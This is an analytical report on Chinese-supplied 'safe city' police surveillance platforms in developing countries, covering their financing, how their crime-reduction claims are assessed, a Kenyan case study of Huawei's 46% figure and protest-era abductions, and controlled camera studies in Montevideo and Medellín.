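# What imported "safe city" surveillance platforms have done in developing countries

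## What a safe city platform is and how its effects are measured

A safe city platform is a police system, sold as a package, that links street cameras, emergency calls, patrol dispatch and data analysis in one command centre. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company and largest supplier, calls its version "Safe City" and began marketing it abroad in 2010, according to Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025). Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America have since bought many of these systems, mostly from Chinese firms and often with loans from Chinese state banks. They hope to reduce crime and respond faster to emergencies. Human rights groups object that governments can also use the cameras to track their opponents, and officials in the United States and elsewhere worry that the Chinese government may obtain the data.

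"Smart city" is a broader term that also covers traffic management, waste collection and online government. Weber (2024), in *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology*, treats policing as one element among several. Greitens (2020), a political scientist who compiled a dataset of Chinese sales from 2008 to 2019, does not consider a city to have a platform if it has only bought cameras from Hikvision, a large Chinese camera maker, because a platform needs software that combines and analyses the data.

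Interception, which means reading or listening to someone's calls, messages or accounts, is a different tool. Recorded Future's *State Digital Surveillance Risk Landscape* (2026) classifies it separately from the surveillance of public space. A government may well have both kinds of tool, sometimes from the same supplier, so it is easy to mistakenly attribute an arrest to the cameras when it began with a tapped phone.

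### From the street to the case file

Suppose two men rob a pharmacy and drive off in a stolen car. A camera on a pole at the next junction films the car and, for a second or two, the driver's face. Dirt on the lens, glare, a dark street, a power cut or a cap pulled low can spoil the picture. Recorded Future notes that when police in Turkey used facial recognition on protesters in March 2025, they reportedly told demonstrators to uncover their faces for filming. In *City Of Langfang improves public security efficiency with Huawei Smart City solution*, a case study of a city near Beijing, Huawei says the network it replaced produced unclear images, risked losing video and had no automatic diagnosis to help the police maintain it.

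The video then travels to the command centre over optical fibre or a radio link. A cut cable or an unpaid telephone company bill disconnects every camera that relies on that link at once. The cameras look the same from the street, so they may still deter thieves until the thieves learn that nobody responds.

Servers at the centre record the video and keep it for a set period, after which new recordings overwrite the old. If a victim reports a robbery too late, the footage will be gone. The way video is stored also determines who can view it. The security trade publication asmag describes a Huawei system whose cloud platform lets several departments view the same feeds. This is useful during a flood or a riot, but it also means that people outside the police have access.

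Number plate recognition software then reads the plate from the video and compares it with a watchlist of vehicles or people the system searches for. The robbers' car is on that list only if its owner has reported the theft and a clerk has typed in the plate correctly. The check fails if the robbers have swapped the plates. If nobody deletes the entry after the police recover the car, they may later stop its lawful owner.

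Faces are harder to match. Facial recognition software turns the driver's face into a string of numbers, compares it with the string for each face on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. Any score above a chosen threshold raises an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also produces more false matches, which are alerts that name the wrong person.

Even a low error rate produces many false alerts when a face recognition system scans a large crowd. For example, if a hypothetical system wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million and has 1,000 people on its watchlist, each innocent passer-by has about a one in a thousand chance of setting off an alert. If 100,000 of them pass in a day, they set off about 100 false alerts. If ten wanted people also pass and the system catches eight, only 8 of that day's roughly 108 alerts are correct. With 10,000 names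 on the watchlist, false alerts rise to about 1,000 a day.

Roberts (2023) argues in *Safety and regulating risks* that the errors fall disproportionately on people with black or brown skin because of biases in the data behind the software. Recorded Future reports that the advocacy group Human Rights Myanmar raised a similar concern about the Myanmar military's software. The group said the software was trained mainly on images of men from the Bamar majority and so produced more false matches for women and ethnic minorities.

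An alert that gets through all this appears on an operator's screen. *The Promise and Peril of "Safe City" Initiatives in Pakistan* (Ahmed 2021) describes the command centre in Lahore as a large hall of pods with four workstations each, under walls of screens. Some screens show live street footage, and others show faces that the software is matching against a database. The network had more than 8,000 cameras, too many for anyone to watch, so in practice an operator looks at whatever an alert or an emergency call brings up. After ninety false alerts, he may dismiss a true one. He may also accept a false one, and then a patrol stops the wrong person.

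Dispatch requires a free car, fuel and an officer with orders to act, none of which vendors supply. Ahmed gives the example of Islamabad, whose platform cost US$125 million. In March 2016, supporters of Mumtaz Qadri, whom the state had just hanged for murdering a provincial governor, marched into the capital, and the platform could do nothing about the mob violence. The cameras had a view of the crowd, but Ahmed finds that authorisation to act was missing.

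If the patrol misses the car, the recording may still help an investigator. To use it in court, the police have to show when and where the camera filmed it and that nobody has altered the file since. The defence can challenge the recording if the camera's clock was wrong or there is no log of who copied the file. *A Sense of Security*, a white paper by the American supplier Motorola Solutions, credits cameras with both deterring crime and helping prosecutors win cases. These effects are separate, because a system could help solve many robberies without preventing any, and the crime rate would not reflect the robberies solved.

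### Who sells the platforms and who pays

Huawei sells every part of a safe city platform, from the network to the command centre. ZTE, its closest Chinese competitor, sells a similar package on a smaller scale. Hikvision and its rival Dahua mostly supply the cameras, and in 2022 they held nearly 40% of the world market, according to Feldstein's *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (2022). CEIEC, a Chinese state-owned electronics trading company, has acted as main contractor, most prominently for Ecuador's emergency camera network. The company that wins the contract does not always make the most important software. Carter and Carter note that Huawei's systems routinely include facial recognition from YITU, a smaller Chinese specialist.

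Chinese and non-Chinese firms compete for the same customers, and wealthier governments tend to buy from several suppliers. Feldstein found that in Saudi Arabia, Huawei had contracts to build safe cities, while Japan's NEC provided facial recognition cameras and Britain's BAE supplied mass surveillance systems that included internet interception. Chinese firms are particularly strong in poorer markets. Weber, in a study supported by the US-funded National Endowment for Democracy, found no sign of a unified Chinese strategy to export repression. He attributes the spread of Chinese systems to commercial skill, state backing and a willingness to sell in developing markets that competitors often ignore.

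Credit is a large part of the offer. A tied loan is credit that the borrower must spend on suppliers from the lender's country. *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (Semafor, 2026) describes a typical deal in which the state-owned Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank) lends US$250 million on condition that the borrower buys cameras from Hikvision and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. In such deals the bank often pays the supplier directly, so much of the money never leaves China, though the borrowing government still owes the debt. Eleven African governments have together spent more than US$2 billion on such systems.

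The condition rules out open competition, but the price may still be good. According to *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, state subsidies often make Chinese bids 30 to 40% lower than Western ones.

In Ghana, for example, Roberts reports that the government signed a US$176 million contract in 2012 with Huawei and Beijing Everyway Traffic & Lighting Technology for 800 cameras. A second phase, signed in 2018, added 8,400 cameras, with US$200 million from China Eximbank and US$35.5 million from a commercial bank, Barclays Bank of Ghana. Eximbank provided 85% of the second phase's financing, about the usual ceiling for export credit.

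Dividing the totals by the number of cameras gives US$220,000 per camera in the first phase and about US$28,000 in the second. These figures are not camera prices, because the project also included 50 number plate readers, an expanded data centre, a new backup data centre, a video transmission network and a video analysis system. Much of the early money presumably went into equipment of this kind, which a government buys once and can then extend cheaply if the new cameras work with the old servers.

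A buyer becomes dependent on the supplier through that proviso. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (CSIS, 2019) warns that high replacement costs may lock countries in after they adopt Huawei's equipment. Maintenance adds to the dependence. A loan may cover servicing in the early years, but the ministry eventually has to find money for electricity, network rental, software licences, spare parts and operators' wages, and it must keep repaying the loan whether or not the cameras work. If the ministry falls out with the supplier, no other company can easily take over. Ahmed reports that nearly half of Lahore's cameras were out of action in 2020 because of a dispute with Huawei.

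Vendor access is the ability of a supplier's staff to reach a customer's system or data, with or without the customer's knowledge. The most innocent reason for it is ordinary maintenance, since technicians need to get into the system to repair it.

### How many governments have bought one

In March 2026, the publication China-Africa Security Radar counted at least 26 African countries with Chinese safe city systems that were operating, planned or stalled. A new deal in Guinea prompted the count, which *Chinese Companies Expand Surveillance Projects in Africa* (Shinn, 2026) summarises. Under the deal, a China Eximbank loan will pay for surveillance at 324 sites in eight cities. Because the count treats stalled projects the same as working ones, it is a better measure of demand and salesmanship than of surveillance.

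The CSIS researchers searched company websites, ministry pages, promotional videos and news reports in English and Chinese up to September 2019, and found 73 Huawei agreements in 52 countries. They included memoranda of understanding as well as contracts, and one agreement might cover a whole country or a single private development. For the same year, Carter and Carter cite a figure of 700 cities in more than 100 countries. That figure is higher partly because it counts cities instead of agreements, and probably also because CSIS could include only deals it found in public sources.

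*Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, a review from the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, gathered estimates of how many countries have bought Chinese systems. They range from 47 to more than 100, depending on whether the researchers counted AI surveillance, data platforms or smart city technology of any kind. The review adds that none of these figures measures how the buyers use what they bought.

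### Why crime figures rarely settle the matter

Registered crime means the offences that police record, which can be far fewer than people commit or report. A platform affects how much crime police record as well as how much occurs. When somebody answers the emergency number, victims report crimes they would not have bothered to report before, so a system that works well can push registered crime up. But a commander who has promised results from an expensive purchase has a reason to lower the figure by recording a robbery as lost property, or by not recording it.

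Figures on police activity are also hard to interpret. Lahore's safe city authority issued 1.98 million electronic traffic fines in 2020. Ahmed asks how many violations took place and how many the cameras caught. Without those numbers, the total cannot show whether the roads became safer.

Police tend to put cameras where crime is high, so a simple comparison of streets with and without cameras can make cameras look like a cause of crime. Comparing crime before and after installation can make cameras look more effective than they are. If a city buys them after an unusually bad year, crime will probably fall the next year anyway, because unusual years seldom repeat. Cities also rarely introduce a platform without other changes that could affect crime, such as more patrol cars, new recruits or a new police chief. Platforms that opened shortly before 2020 were soon followed by pandemic lockdowns,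 which emptied the streets where robberies happen.

A before-and-after comparison measures the change in crime after installation, with no comparison area. Vendors and ministries use it most. It cannot separate the platform's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period, so it can overstate or understate what the platform did. For example, a platform that slowed a rise in crime could still look like a failure.

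A difference-in-differences estimate is the change in crime where the police installed cameras minus the change over the same period where they did not. A recession, a lockdown or a new recording rule that affects both areas equally does not change the estimate.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that crime in both areas would have changed by the same amount without the cameras. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they check whether crime in the two areas had changed similarly in the years before installation. Carter and Carter, who studied digital repression in countries that bought Huawei technology, noted that buyers differ systematically from non-buyers, so they used a related method that builds a separate artificial comparison for each buyer from other countries' data.

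Displacement happens when crime moves to places without cameras instead of disappearing, and it can make a difference-in-differences estimate overstate the benefit of the cameras. If ten robberies move from a street with cameras to the comparison street, the first street has ten fewer and the second has ten more, so the estimate is a reduction of twenty even though the city has as many robberies as before. Cameras can also lower crime on the comparison street, because thieves who do not know where the cameras are may stay away from the whole district. The estimate then misses part of the benefit. Careful studies therefore look separately at the streets next to the cameras.

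A platform is harder to study than a set of cameras. Its command centre may serve the whole city from the day it opens, which leaves no district without the platform for comparison, and other cities differ in too many ways to be easy substitutes. Even a sound estimate would give only the combined effect of the cameras, the emergency line and faster dispatch.

### Grades of evidence

Vendor claims are the weakest evidence of a platform's effects, though they are good evidence of what a company promised. CSIS found a Huawei presentation claiming that in "XX Safe City" violent crime had fallen 15%, the share of cases cleared had risen 45%, emergency response time had dropped from 10 minutes to 4.5, and citizen satisfaction had risen from 60.2% to 98.3%. The presentation did not name the city, the period or a source, so nobody can check these figures.

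An official statistic is better because an identifiable office issues it and outsiders can compare it with figures for other years and cities. But the count still comes from the body whose performance is in question, and it is usually presented as a before-and-after comparison. An official figure deserves more weight when it contradicts a vendor's or minister's claim of success, since the police seldom have a motive to make their own purchase look bad.

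Journalists can obtain evidence that neither the companies nor the police will publish, such as contracts, internal messages, and accounts from officers and engineers. The strength of their investigations depends on the documents behind them and on whether more than one source confirms a point. Reports by advocacy groups and research institutes are about as reliable, and their publishers also have interests. Several of the most cited reports come from organizations that receive US government funding, and Recorded Future sells its risk ratings to companies. These interests don't make the findings wrong. When several reports repeat a claim, it often comes from a single original article.

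A court record carries more weight on an individual case, because two sides have contested it and a judge has ruled on the facts. It can establish that a false match led to a particular person's detention, but not how often that happens, since most people whom the police wrongly stop never sue. Where courts bend to the government, the absence of rulings against the police means little.

Establishing whether cameras changed crime requires a study with a comparison group, and hardly any such studies exist for imported platforms. Feldstein quotes Greitens's judgement that rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese platforms outside China is "thin to nonexistent". For ordinary cameras, Security Boulevard's *China is Fueling Surveillance Technology Adoption in Latin America* (2025) reports that a review of 40 years of studies, from countries such as Britain and South Korea, found that crime fell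 by 13% in areas with cameras. The vendor of "XX Safe City" claims a similar fall of 15%, but only for violent crime. Neither figure is much help in predicting what cameras would do in a city where police patrols have no fuel.

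## Nairobi's claimed 46% fall in crime and the protests of 2024 and 2025

Huawei's crime figure for Kenya, unlike the results for "XX Safe City", has a stated place, period and source. Since 2016 the company has said that crime fell by 46% from 2014 to 2015 in the parts of Nairobi and Mombasa that its platform covered. Kenya was Huawei's first safe city customer in Africa. A decade later, human rights groups accused Kenya's security forces of tracking and abducting protesters.

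### What Safaricom and Huawei built

In September 2013 fighters from al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group, killed 67 people at the Westgate shopping centre in Nairobi. Politicians came under intense pressure to respond, according to the online magazine Coda Story. The next year the government contracted Safaricom, Kenya's largest telephone company, to design and build a surveillance and communication system for Nairobi and Mombasa, with Huawei as its technology partner. According to IT-Online, Safaricom would run the system for five years and then hand it over. The Kenyan state owns about a third of Safaricom, which holds the call and location records of most of the country's mobile phone users.

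*The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa*, a series by the American privacy group EPIC, puts the Nairobi network at 1,800 high-definition cameras and 200 traffic surveillance units. A national command centre at police headquarters supports more than 9,000 officers and 195 police stations. The other parts are emergency call-taking and dispatch, a 4G radio network, number plate recognition and software that detects violations, according to the Kenyan technology site TechArena (2016). Before the system was installed, Nairobi police answered calls in the order they came in and could take hours to arrive, according to *Huawei's surveillance tech in Kenya* (Francois, 2020). Dispatchers can now locate each patrol by satellite.

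Kenya has spent US$219 million on smart city surveillance technology, according to Institute of Development Studies (IDS) findings reported in IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). The 2014 contract accounts for only part of that total.

It is less clear whether the cameras recognise faces. TechArena's 2016 list does not include facial recognition. Nor does Engineering News' *Safe city systems to support smart city development in Africa*, which describes the Nairobi cameras that year as a source of video evidence, number plates and live pictures. A later part of EPIC's series says almost 2,000 police cameras are capable of it, though cameras with that capacity may not be using it. Amnesty International's *This Fear, Everyone Is Feeling It* (2025) goes further and describes central Nairobi as densely monitored by facial recognition cameras.

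The platform faced its most serious emergency in January 2019, when al-Shabaab gunmen attacked a Nairobi hotel. Francois reports that the command centre tracked and dispatched responders in real time and traced the attackers' vehicle, and that the siege ended in less than 24 hours. The two people who vouch for the system's help are a Huawei executive and someone who was still at police college that day and watched the attack on television. Their account is plausible, because a working command centre should be able to locate patrols and trace a car, but neither is an independent witness.

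### Where the 46% came from

In July 2016 TechArena reported that crime had fallen by 46% in the areas with the new system, citing an annual report from the Kenyan police. Huawei repeated the figure later that year in a press release for its Safe City summit in Nairobi, available on wallstreet-online as *Huawei Hosts Safe City Summit in Africa*. ITWeb Africa's *ICT collaboration adds layer of safety to Nairobi, Mombasa* gave the figure in nearly the same words. In that article Dean Yu, the head of Huawei Kenya, said criminals used to act without fear but now look up, see a camera and think again. He gave no numbers for particular offences, only a "feeling" that car theft and pickpocketing had gone down.

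The claim became broader as people repeated it. IT-Online's article omitted the limit to covered areas and listed the 46% fall beside a 14% rise in international visitors. By 2020, Francois described the 46% as a drop in crime across Nairobi and reported that the government planned to extend the system to Kisumu, Nakuru and Eldoret.

The claim that crime fell 46% across the whole of Nairobi is wrong. The Kenya National Bureau of Statistics, whose numbers Francois also gives, lists 6,732 reported crimes in the city in 2014 and 7,434 in 2017, an increase of about 10%. A 46% fall would have left about 3,600 in 2015, and crime would then have had to more than double in two years to reach the 2017 figure. CSIS checked the claim against the National Police Service's report and found a smaller decrease in Nairobi in 2015 and a slight increase in Mombasa.

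Huawei's original claim is harder to dismiss, because it concerned only the covered areas and the police figures are for entire cities. If those areas had a fifth of Nairobi's crime, and crime fell by 46% there and did not change elsewhere, the city's total would have fallen by only 9%, which fits a "smaller decrease". Mombasa's figures are harder to reconcile with the claim. If its covered areas also had a fifth of the city's crime and saw the same 46% fall, crime in the rest of the city would have had to rise by more than 11% in one year for the total to go up at all. Displacement could produce such a rise, but then the city as a whole would have gained nothing.

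The dates are a problem too. CSIS says Huawei's equipment was installed in 2014. TechArena wrote in mid-2016 that Huawei had helped deliver the project "last year", and Yu said in October 2016 that the platform had been in place for a year. If he was right, it started work around October 2015, and the 46% figure mostly compares two periods before it was running. Cameras might have deterred some thieves before the command centre was ready, but the centre could not have sped up police dispatch until it was operating.

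### What it would take to test the claim

To judge the 46% figure, a reader would need a map of the covered areas and the date it was drawn. An analyst who chose the boundaries after seeing the crime figures could easily include the streets where crime happened to fall. The reader would also need the underlying counts, because a drop from 26 robberies to 14 is a fall of 46%, and a small district can easily see a change of that size by chance.

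Street cameras could plausibly deter car theft and pickpocketing but can do little about fraud or violence at home, so the types of offence matter. With only about 7,000 reported crimes a year in a city of more than four million people, even a small change in how many victims go to the police could change the total more than the cameras did.

Testing the claimed 46% fall in crime requires, above all, a comparison area elsewhere in Nairobi. Researchers have since made such comparisons in Montevideo and Medellín. Nairobi's police stations presumably hold the records needed for one, because they book offences locally. EPIC concluded that the lack of data makes the benefits of the Kenyan system hard to establish.

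Huawei often advertises dramatic improvements in response times, crime rates and case-solving, and CSIS judged some of the claimed benefits "grossly exaggerated". Huawei's customer numbers are also open to question. The company claimed on its website to have deployments in 230 cities in 90 countries, about three times as many as the 73 agreements CSIS could find.

In Bloomberg Businessweek's *Huawei’s Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype*, Huawei responded that equipment belonging to smaller "tactical projects" explained the gap in the number of cities. It also said that before-and-after crime statistics can mislead, because its technology greatly increases a police force's ability to analyse crime rates. This is a fair point, and better recording may partly explain why registered crime in Nairobi was higher by 2017.

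But the 46% is also a before-and-after comparison, and better recording should have raised the 2015 figure too. Huawei cannot consistently dismiss the rise on these grounds and still claim the fall. The company said it relied on information from its customers. When Bloomberg Businessweek asked them, the Nairobi police did not reply and the interior ministry declined to comment, so neither Huawei nor its customers explained how anyone had arrived at 46%.

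People who know the city disagree about whether the cameras deter anyone. Thomas Lynch, an analyst at the research firm IHS Markit who visited Nairobi before and after the launch, told Francois that residents felt safer moving around. A Nairobi writer in Coda Story had not heard of a robber who saw a camera and walked away. Adam Lane, Huawei's public affairs director for the region, told Francois that crime also depends on lighting, drug use, unemployment and inequality, which the system cannot address.

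### The abductions and the phone

In June 2024 young Kenyans who had organised largely on TikTok and X began protesting against a finance bill that would have raised taxes on everyday goods. The protests spread to 44 of the country's 47 counties. On 25 June some protesters entered parliament, and police fired live rounds. Over the following months, men, often masked and in plain clothes, seized people who had been prominent on the streets or online.

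The state-funded Kenya National Commission on Human Rights had documented at least 73 abductions by August 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Kenya* (2024), and more than 80 by January 2025, according to Semafor's *Kenya’s Safaricom faces abductions backlash* (2025). Amnesty International's estimate for the period since June 2024, which includes a second wave of protests in June 2025, is 128 people killed, 83 forcibly disappeared and at least 3,000 arbitrarily arrested. Officials at first denied the abductions. President William Ruto later acknowledged wrongdoing by the security forces, according to Geeska's *Kenya’s crackdown goes digital, Amnesty warns*.

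IDS concluded that the authorities had used surveillance to monitor activists during the protests, and that several of those activists were later abducted. CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), a law firm summary that repeats this conclusion, does not specify which surveillance tool was used. The IDS study was about smart city cameras in eleven countries, but that does not establish that cameras were used to monitor these activists. In IPS's *African Governments Are Using “smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* (2026), the study's co-editor Wairagala Wakabi gave Uganda and Zimbabwe, but not Kenya, as examples of facial recognition being used against dissent. In the Kenyan cases described in any detail, most of the evidence concerns phones.

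A mobile phone connects to nearby masts, and for every call or text the operator logs the time, the other number and the mast. Triangulation combines the signals from several masts to narrow the phone's position to a radius. A serving paramilitary officer told the Kenyan newspaper Nation, for its October 2024 investigation *How Kenyan police use mobile phones to track, capture suspects*, that a sensor then alerts the team when they are about ten metres from the phone, and they get out and cordon off the area.

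Kenyan police need a court order to obtain these records. Nation's investigation found that they could get the records without one, through a team of officers attached to Safaricom's headquarters. A British company, Neural Technologies, had worked with Safaricom since 2012 on software that made the searches almost instant. The cases Nation examined in detail date from 2017 and 2021, so they show that police had this access before the protests, but not that police used it on a protester.

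Better evidence came out at the trial of David Mokaya, a university student whom prosecutors accused of publishing false information about Ruto on social media in November 2024. In September 2025 a police officer stationed at Safaricom testified under defence questioning that police had traced and triangulated calls in the case without a court order, and that he did not know the law required one. He had no obvious reason to invent an admission that damaged his own side. His testimony establishes that police used phone location without a court order to find someone over a political post, though in a prosecution and not an abduction.

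The link is weaker for Bernard Kavuli, a government critic. OCCRP's *Kenyan Police Under Fire in Court Cases About Abductions* recounts that four masked men in a white car seized him on 22 December 2024. He was missing for more than two weeks. In an affidavit, Kavuli described suspicious calls shortly before he was seized, and Amnesty International thinks his captors may have rung him to make his phone generate location data. That would work technically, but strange calls have many other explanations. His case went to court with those of five other people, and DW reports that the Law Society of Kenya asked for an order that police either produce the six or have their inspector general appear.

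Safaricom has consistently denied wrongdoing, but its wording has changed. In 2024 it told Nation that it released call records to police only under a court order. In its 2025 letter to Amnesty International, its lawyers gave a broader condition, saying that access required "appropriate legal instruments" or "other clearly defined circumstances permitted by law". They also said Safaricom's systems were not designed to track anyone's live location, but several former and current officers had told Nation that live tracking was possible from mast data. The lawyers declined to comment on Mokaya's trial because the case was still before the court. The police did not answer Nation's questions, and Amnesty International found no sign that Safaricom had investigated the allegations.

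The records could also identify abductors. After the blogger Albert Ojwang died in police custody in June 2025, the police oversight authority went to court for Safaricom data on phones allegedly connected to his killing, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Safaricom dragged to court following allegations that the company is complicit* (2025). What such data can prove depends on who extracts it, and in Kenya that can be colleagues of the accused. Nation found that after Trevor Ndwiga Nyaga, a terrorism suspect on bond, disappeared in 2021, the court received two sets of records for the same phone and period. One placed him on the way to the Somali border and the other in Nairobi.

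### Other tools, and the street cameras

Many cases began with something the person had posted publicly, which police could read without a surveillance platform. Police arrested Ojwang over his online activity. They also arrested Rose Njeri, a software engineer whose website let visitors email members of parliament about the 2025 finance bill, and a court later dropped the charges against her. Another software developer, Mary Wachuka Maina, alleges in a lawsuit that aides and associates of Ruto hired her in late 2023 to build a system for monitoring critics online, but that the deal collapsed before they paid her. The men she is suing deny it.

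Police also searched phones directly. Several young activists told Amnesty International that officers had used threats or violence to make them unlock their phones. In December 2024 prosecutors asked a court for access to the phones and social media accounts of fourteen people whom police had detained at a protest against the abductions, and the court refused. In May 2025 somebody installed FlexiSpy on two filmmakers' phones while the phones were in police custody. FlexiSpy is commercial spyware that intercepts communications without relying on surveillance cameras. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found it by examining the phones.

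Amnesty International's chapter on surveillance does not attribute any arrest or abduction to street cameras. It mentions the cameras as part of a wider growth in surveillance and because Nairobi's main protests take place where they are densest. Police could still have used them. Officers watching the command centre's screens could have followed someone leaving a march, and the person would have had no way of knowing. The centre's staff had earlier been accused of misusing it to track people. In May 2016 a local paper, The Nairobian, reported that a senior traffic officer there had helped a private auctioneer find people who had defaulted on loans and seize their property.

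The cameras may not have been of much use by the time of the protests. In *Rex Masai inquest exposes Nairobi's crippled CCTV network*, Gitonga reports that only about 20% of the cameras in the central business district were operational, according to evidence at the inquest into the death of Masai, a young man shot during the June 2024 demonstrations. A network in that state would be a poor way to follow activists or to find out who shot him.

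In June 2026 Kenya's interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, announced a facial recognition system for six cities that would link cameras to national identity databases. He said the aim was to identify hired "goons" who loot and destroy property during demonstrations. Capital FM Kenya's *Govt Plans Sh25bn Facial Recognition System to Track Protest “Goons”* (2026) puts the cost at up to 25 billion shillings, roughly US$190 million, with deployment due in three to six months.

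Amnesty International reported that in June 2025 police failed to stop violent agitators from attacking protesters, and even accompanied some of the agitators. A system that matches faces against the national identity register would identify peaceful marchers as easily as looters, and police would no longer need a phone number or social media post to trace them.

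## Controlled studies of police cameras in Montevideo and Medellín

Economists have studied police cameras in Montevideo, the capital of Uruguay, and Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, by comparing places that got cameras with places that had none, month by month. In both cities, reported crime fell by about a fifth where the cameras went up. That is less than half the fall Huawei claims for Nairobi, but the evidence is much better because Nairobi has no such comparison.

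### Montevideo's cameras

Uruguay's interior minister, Eduardo Bonomi, announced cameras for Montevideo's old town and centre before the government invited bids. According to Jaramillo, in *Uruguay increases its security through video surveillance*, he said crime had dropped by 70% in areas of other countries with such systems. The contract went to SONDA, a Chilean technology company, which began the project in 2013.

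By the end of 2014 the system had 900 cameras in five zones, according to The Standard CIO's *Montevideo disminuye delincuencia con avanzado sistema de videovigilancia* (2015). Software raised an alarm when it detected a pattern of behaviour that operators had listed as suspicious. The operators sat beside dispatchers, who could radio a patrol. The cameras could film a recognisable face from up to 40 metres away, but the software did not match faces automatically.

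PlateSmart, the American company that supplied number plate recognition, says its 20 cameras went up between April and June 2015, after the period the economists studied. The economists' results therefore concern ordinary street cameras, the people watching them and the patrols that responded. Uruguay imported the system as a package, but SONDA assembled it from several companies' products, and it lacked the facial recognition that Huawei routinely includes.

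The Standard CIO credits the cameras with a 49% fall in crime nationally and a 60% fall in the old town. The national figure is implausible because the 900 cameras were in one city. SONDA (2023) claims more narrowly on its website that crime halved in the monitored areas, but gives no dates or comparison area.

### How the Montevideo estimate works

For *Police-Monitored Cameras and Crime* (2018), Munyo and Rossi obtained the location and installation date of every camera in Montevideo from the interior ministry. The city's police gave them records of all 273,700 offences reported there from January 2012 to December 2014, with coordinates. The researchers divided the city into 10,868 street segments and counted the crimes on each one every month. By the end of 2014, 277 segments had cameras. Over the three years, those segments averaged 1.69 crimes a month each, against 0.64 for the rest,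 because the police had put the cameras where crime was high.

A difference-in-differences estimate avoids this problem by comparing changes instead of levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monthly thefts fell from 10 to 7 on a street that got cameras, and from 8 to 7 over the same period on a street that did not. The estimated effect is a reduction of 3 − 1 = 2 thefts a month, or 20% of the original 10. A before-and-after comparison of the camera street would have attributed all 3 to the cameras. Comparing the two streets only at the end would have shown no effect, since both had 7.

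Munyo and Rossi made this calculation for all the segments and months at once, using a regression with a constant for each segment and each month. The segment constants remove permanent differences in danger between streets, and the month constants remove anything that affected every street equally.

Their most careful analysis uses only the 277 segments that eventually got cameras. Because installation was staggered, segments still waiting for cameras could serve as a comparison for those that already had them. The ministry had not ranked the sites by priority, so the order depended on practical matters and presumably had little to do with crime. The cameras reduced crime by 0.34 offences per segment per month, or 19%, from an average of 1.79 before installation. Crime on segments about to get cameras had followed the same course as on the others for the six months before installation, and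 the fall appeared in the first month afterwards.

The paper's other estimates use different comparison areas and types of crime:

| Area measured | Compared with | Offences | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments with cameras | Segments still waiting for cameras | All | −19% |
| Segments with cameras | All other segments in the city | All | −30% |
| Segments with cameras | Segments still waiting for cameras | Theft and robbery | −22% |
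| Segments with cameras | All other segments in the city | Theft and robbery | −35% |
| Segments with cameras | Either group | Assault and domestic violence | No clear change |
| Police districts with cameras | Districts outside Montevideo | Theft and robbery | −20% |
| Montevideo districts without cameras | Districts outside Montevideo | Theft and robbery | −18% |

The police classify theft and robbery as mostly outdoor crimes, and assault and domestic violence as mostly indoor ones. Street cameras should affect only outdoor crimes, and the estimates show a fall only in those. If a change in how police recorded crime had caused the fall, it would probably have affected both kinds.

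### Which Montevideo figure to trust

The 30% estimate is probably too high. The regression measures changes in the number of crimes rather than percentage changes, and the camera streets had far more crime than the average street. If crime fell by a tenth across the city for an unrelated reason, a street with 20 crimes would have 2 fewer and a street with 10 would have 1 fewer. The estimate would then include one crime that the cameras had not prevented. The 277 segments are much more alike, so the 19% estimate is less vulnerable to this problem. Munyo and Rossi suggest instead that the estimates differ because criminals also avoided streets near the cameras, which lowered crime on segments that had not yet received cameras and made 19% an underestimate.

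They make a similar argument about the 18% fall in districts without cameras, which they attribute to benefits spreading from the monitored areas. Their own numbers make this hard to believe. The paper's sample sizes imply 14 such districts, each with about 33 fewer thefts and robberies a month, or roughly 470 fewer in all. The 277 camera segments, which make up 2.5% of the city's streets, had a total of only about 330 a month before installation, so the cameras would have had to prevent more crime elsewhere than had taken place on the streets they covered.

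Police reform is a more likely explanation. Over the same three years the government raised police pay, hired more officers, bought new equipment, brought in well-known criminologists to train the force and signed a cooperation agreement with the New York Police Department. If these changes had more effect in the capital than in the provinces, a comparison of the two would include that difference in the estimated effect of the cameras. The paper's headline figure of 20% comes from that comparison. The 19% figure does not, so it is the better one to quote.

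Even the 19% is not the effect of cameras alone, because the police also began patrolling the five targeted areas continuously when the cameras arrived. Officials assured the researchers that the patrols did not follow the installation dates of individual cameras, but the researchers had no patrol records to check this. They describe their result as the joint effect of cameras and extra police. The comparison with indoor crime cannot separate the two, because patrols would also reduce street theft without affecting domestic violence.

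CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of an American database that grades policing research, rates the study "moderately rigorous". The Inter-American Development Bank's *Safe City*, an entry in a catalogue of crime programmes, wrongly calls it experimental, since the sites were not chosen at random.

### Medellín's cameras and their near-random timing

Medellín was more violent than Montevideo. Its homicide rate had fallen from almost 400 per 100,000 people in 1991 to 52 in 2012, but some 400 street gangs still operated, and in some areas the gangs banned killings or taxed thieves. Gómez, Mejía and Tobón (2020), in *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, studied 448 cameras that the city installed between May 2013 and April 2015.

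The cameras were part of a system much like a safe city platform, with an emergency number, satellite tracking of patrols, alarm buttons for residents and a network of police coordination centres. Jaramillo (2011), in *About 1,600 cameras will monitor Medellín*, reported an investment of about US$16.8 million. The camera maker's name does not appear in his article or the study. The cameras could zoom, rotate and film at night, but there is no mention of facial recognition in the study.

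The city chose the sites early in 2013. Analysts entered past crime reports and the positions of 383 existing cameras into mapping software. A tool originally designed for choosing the locations of new shops then produced an unranked list of places. Police and city staff visited each one and discarded false hot spots, such as hospitals, where many homicides were recorded because injured people died there. This left 587 sites.

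The city chose the sites based on crime, but the order in which they got cameras had little to do with crime. It depended on permits, trees, power supply and internet connections, so the timing was close to random. The city had reached 448 sites by April 2015 and did not reach the other 139 until 2018. Because it planned the work district by district, starting in the centre, the researchers allowed monthly changes in crime to differ between districts.

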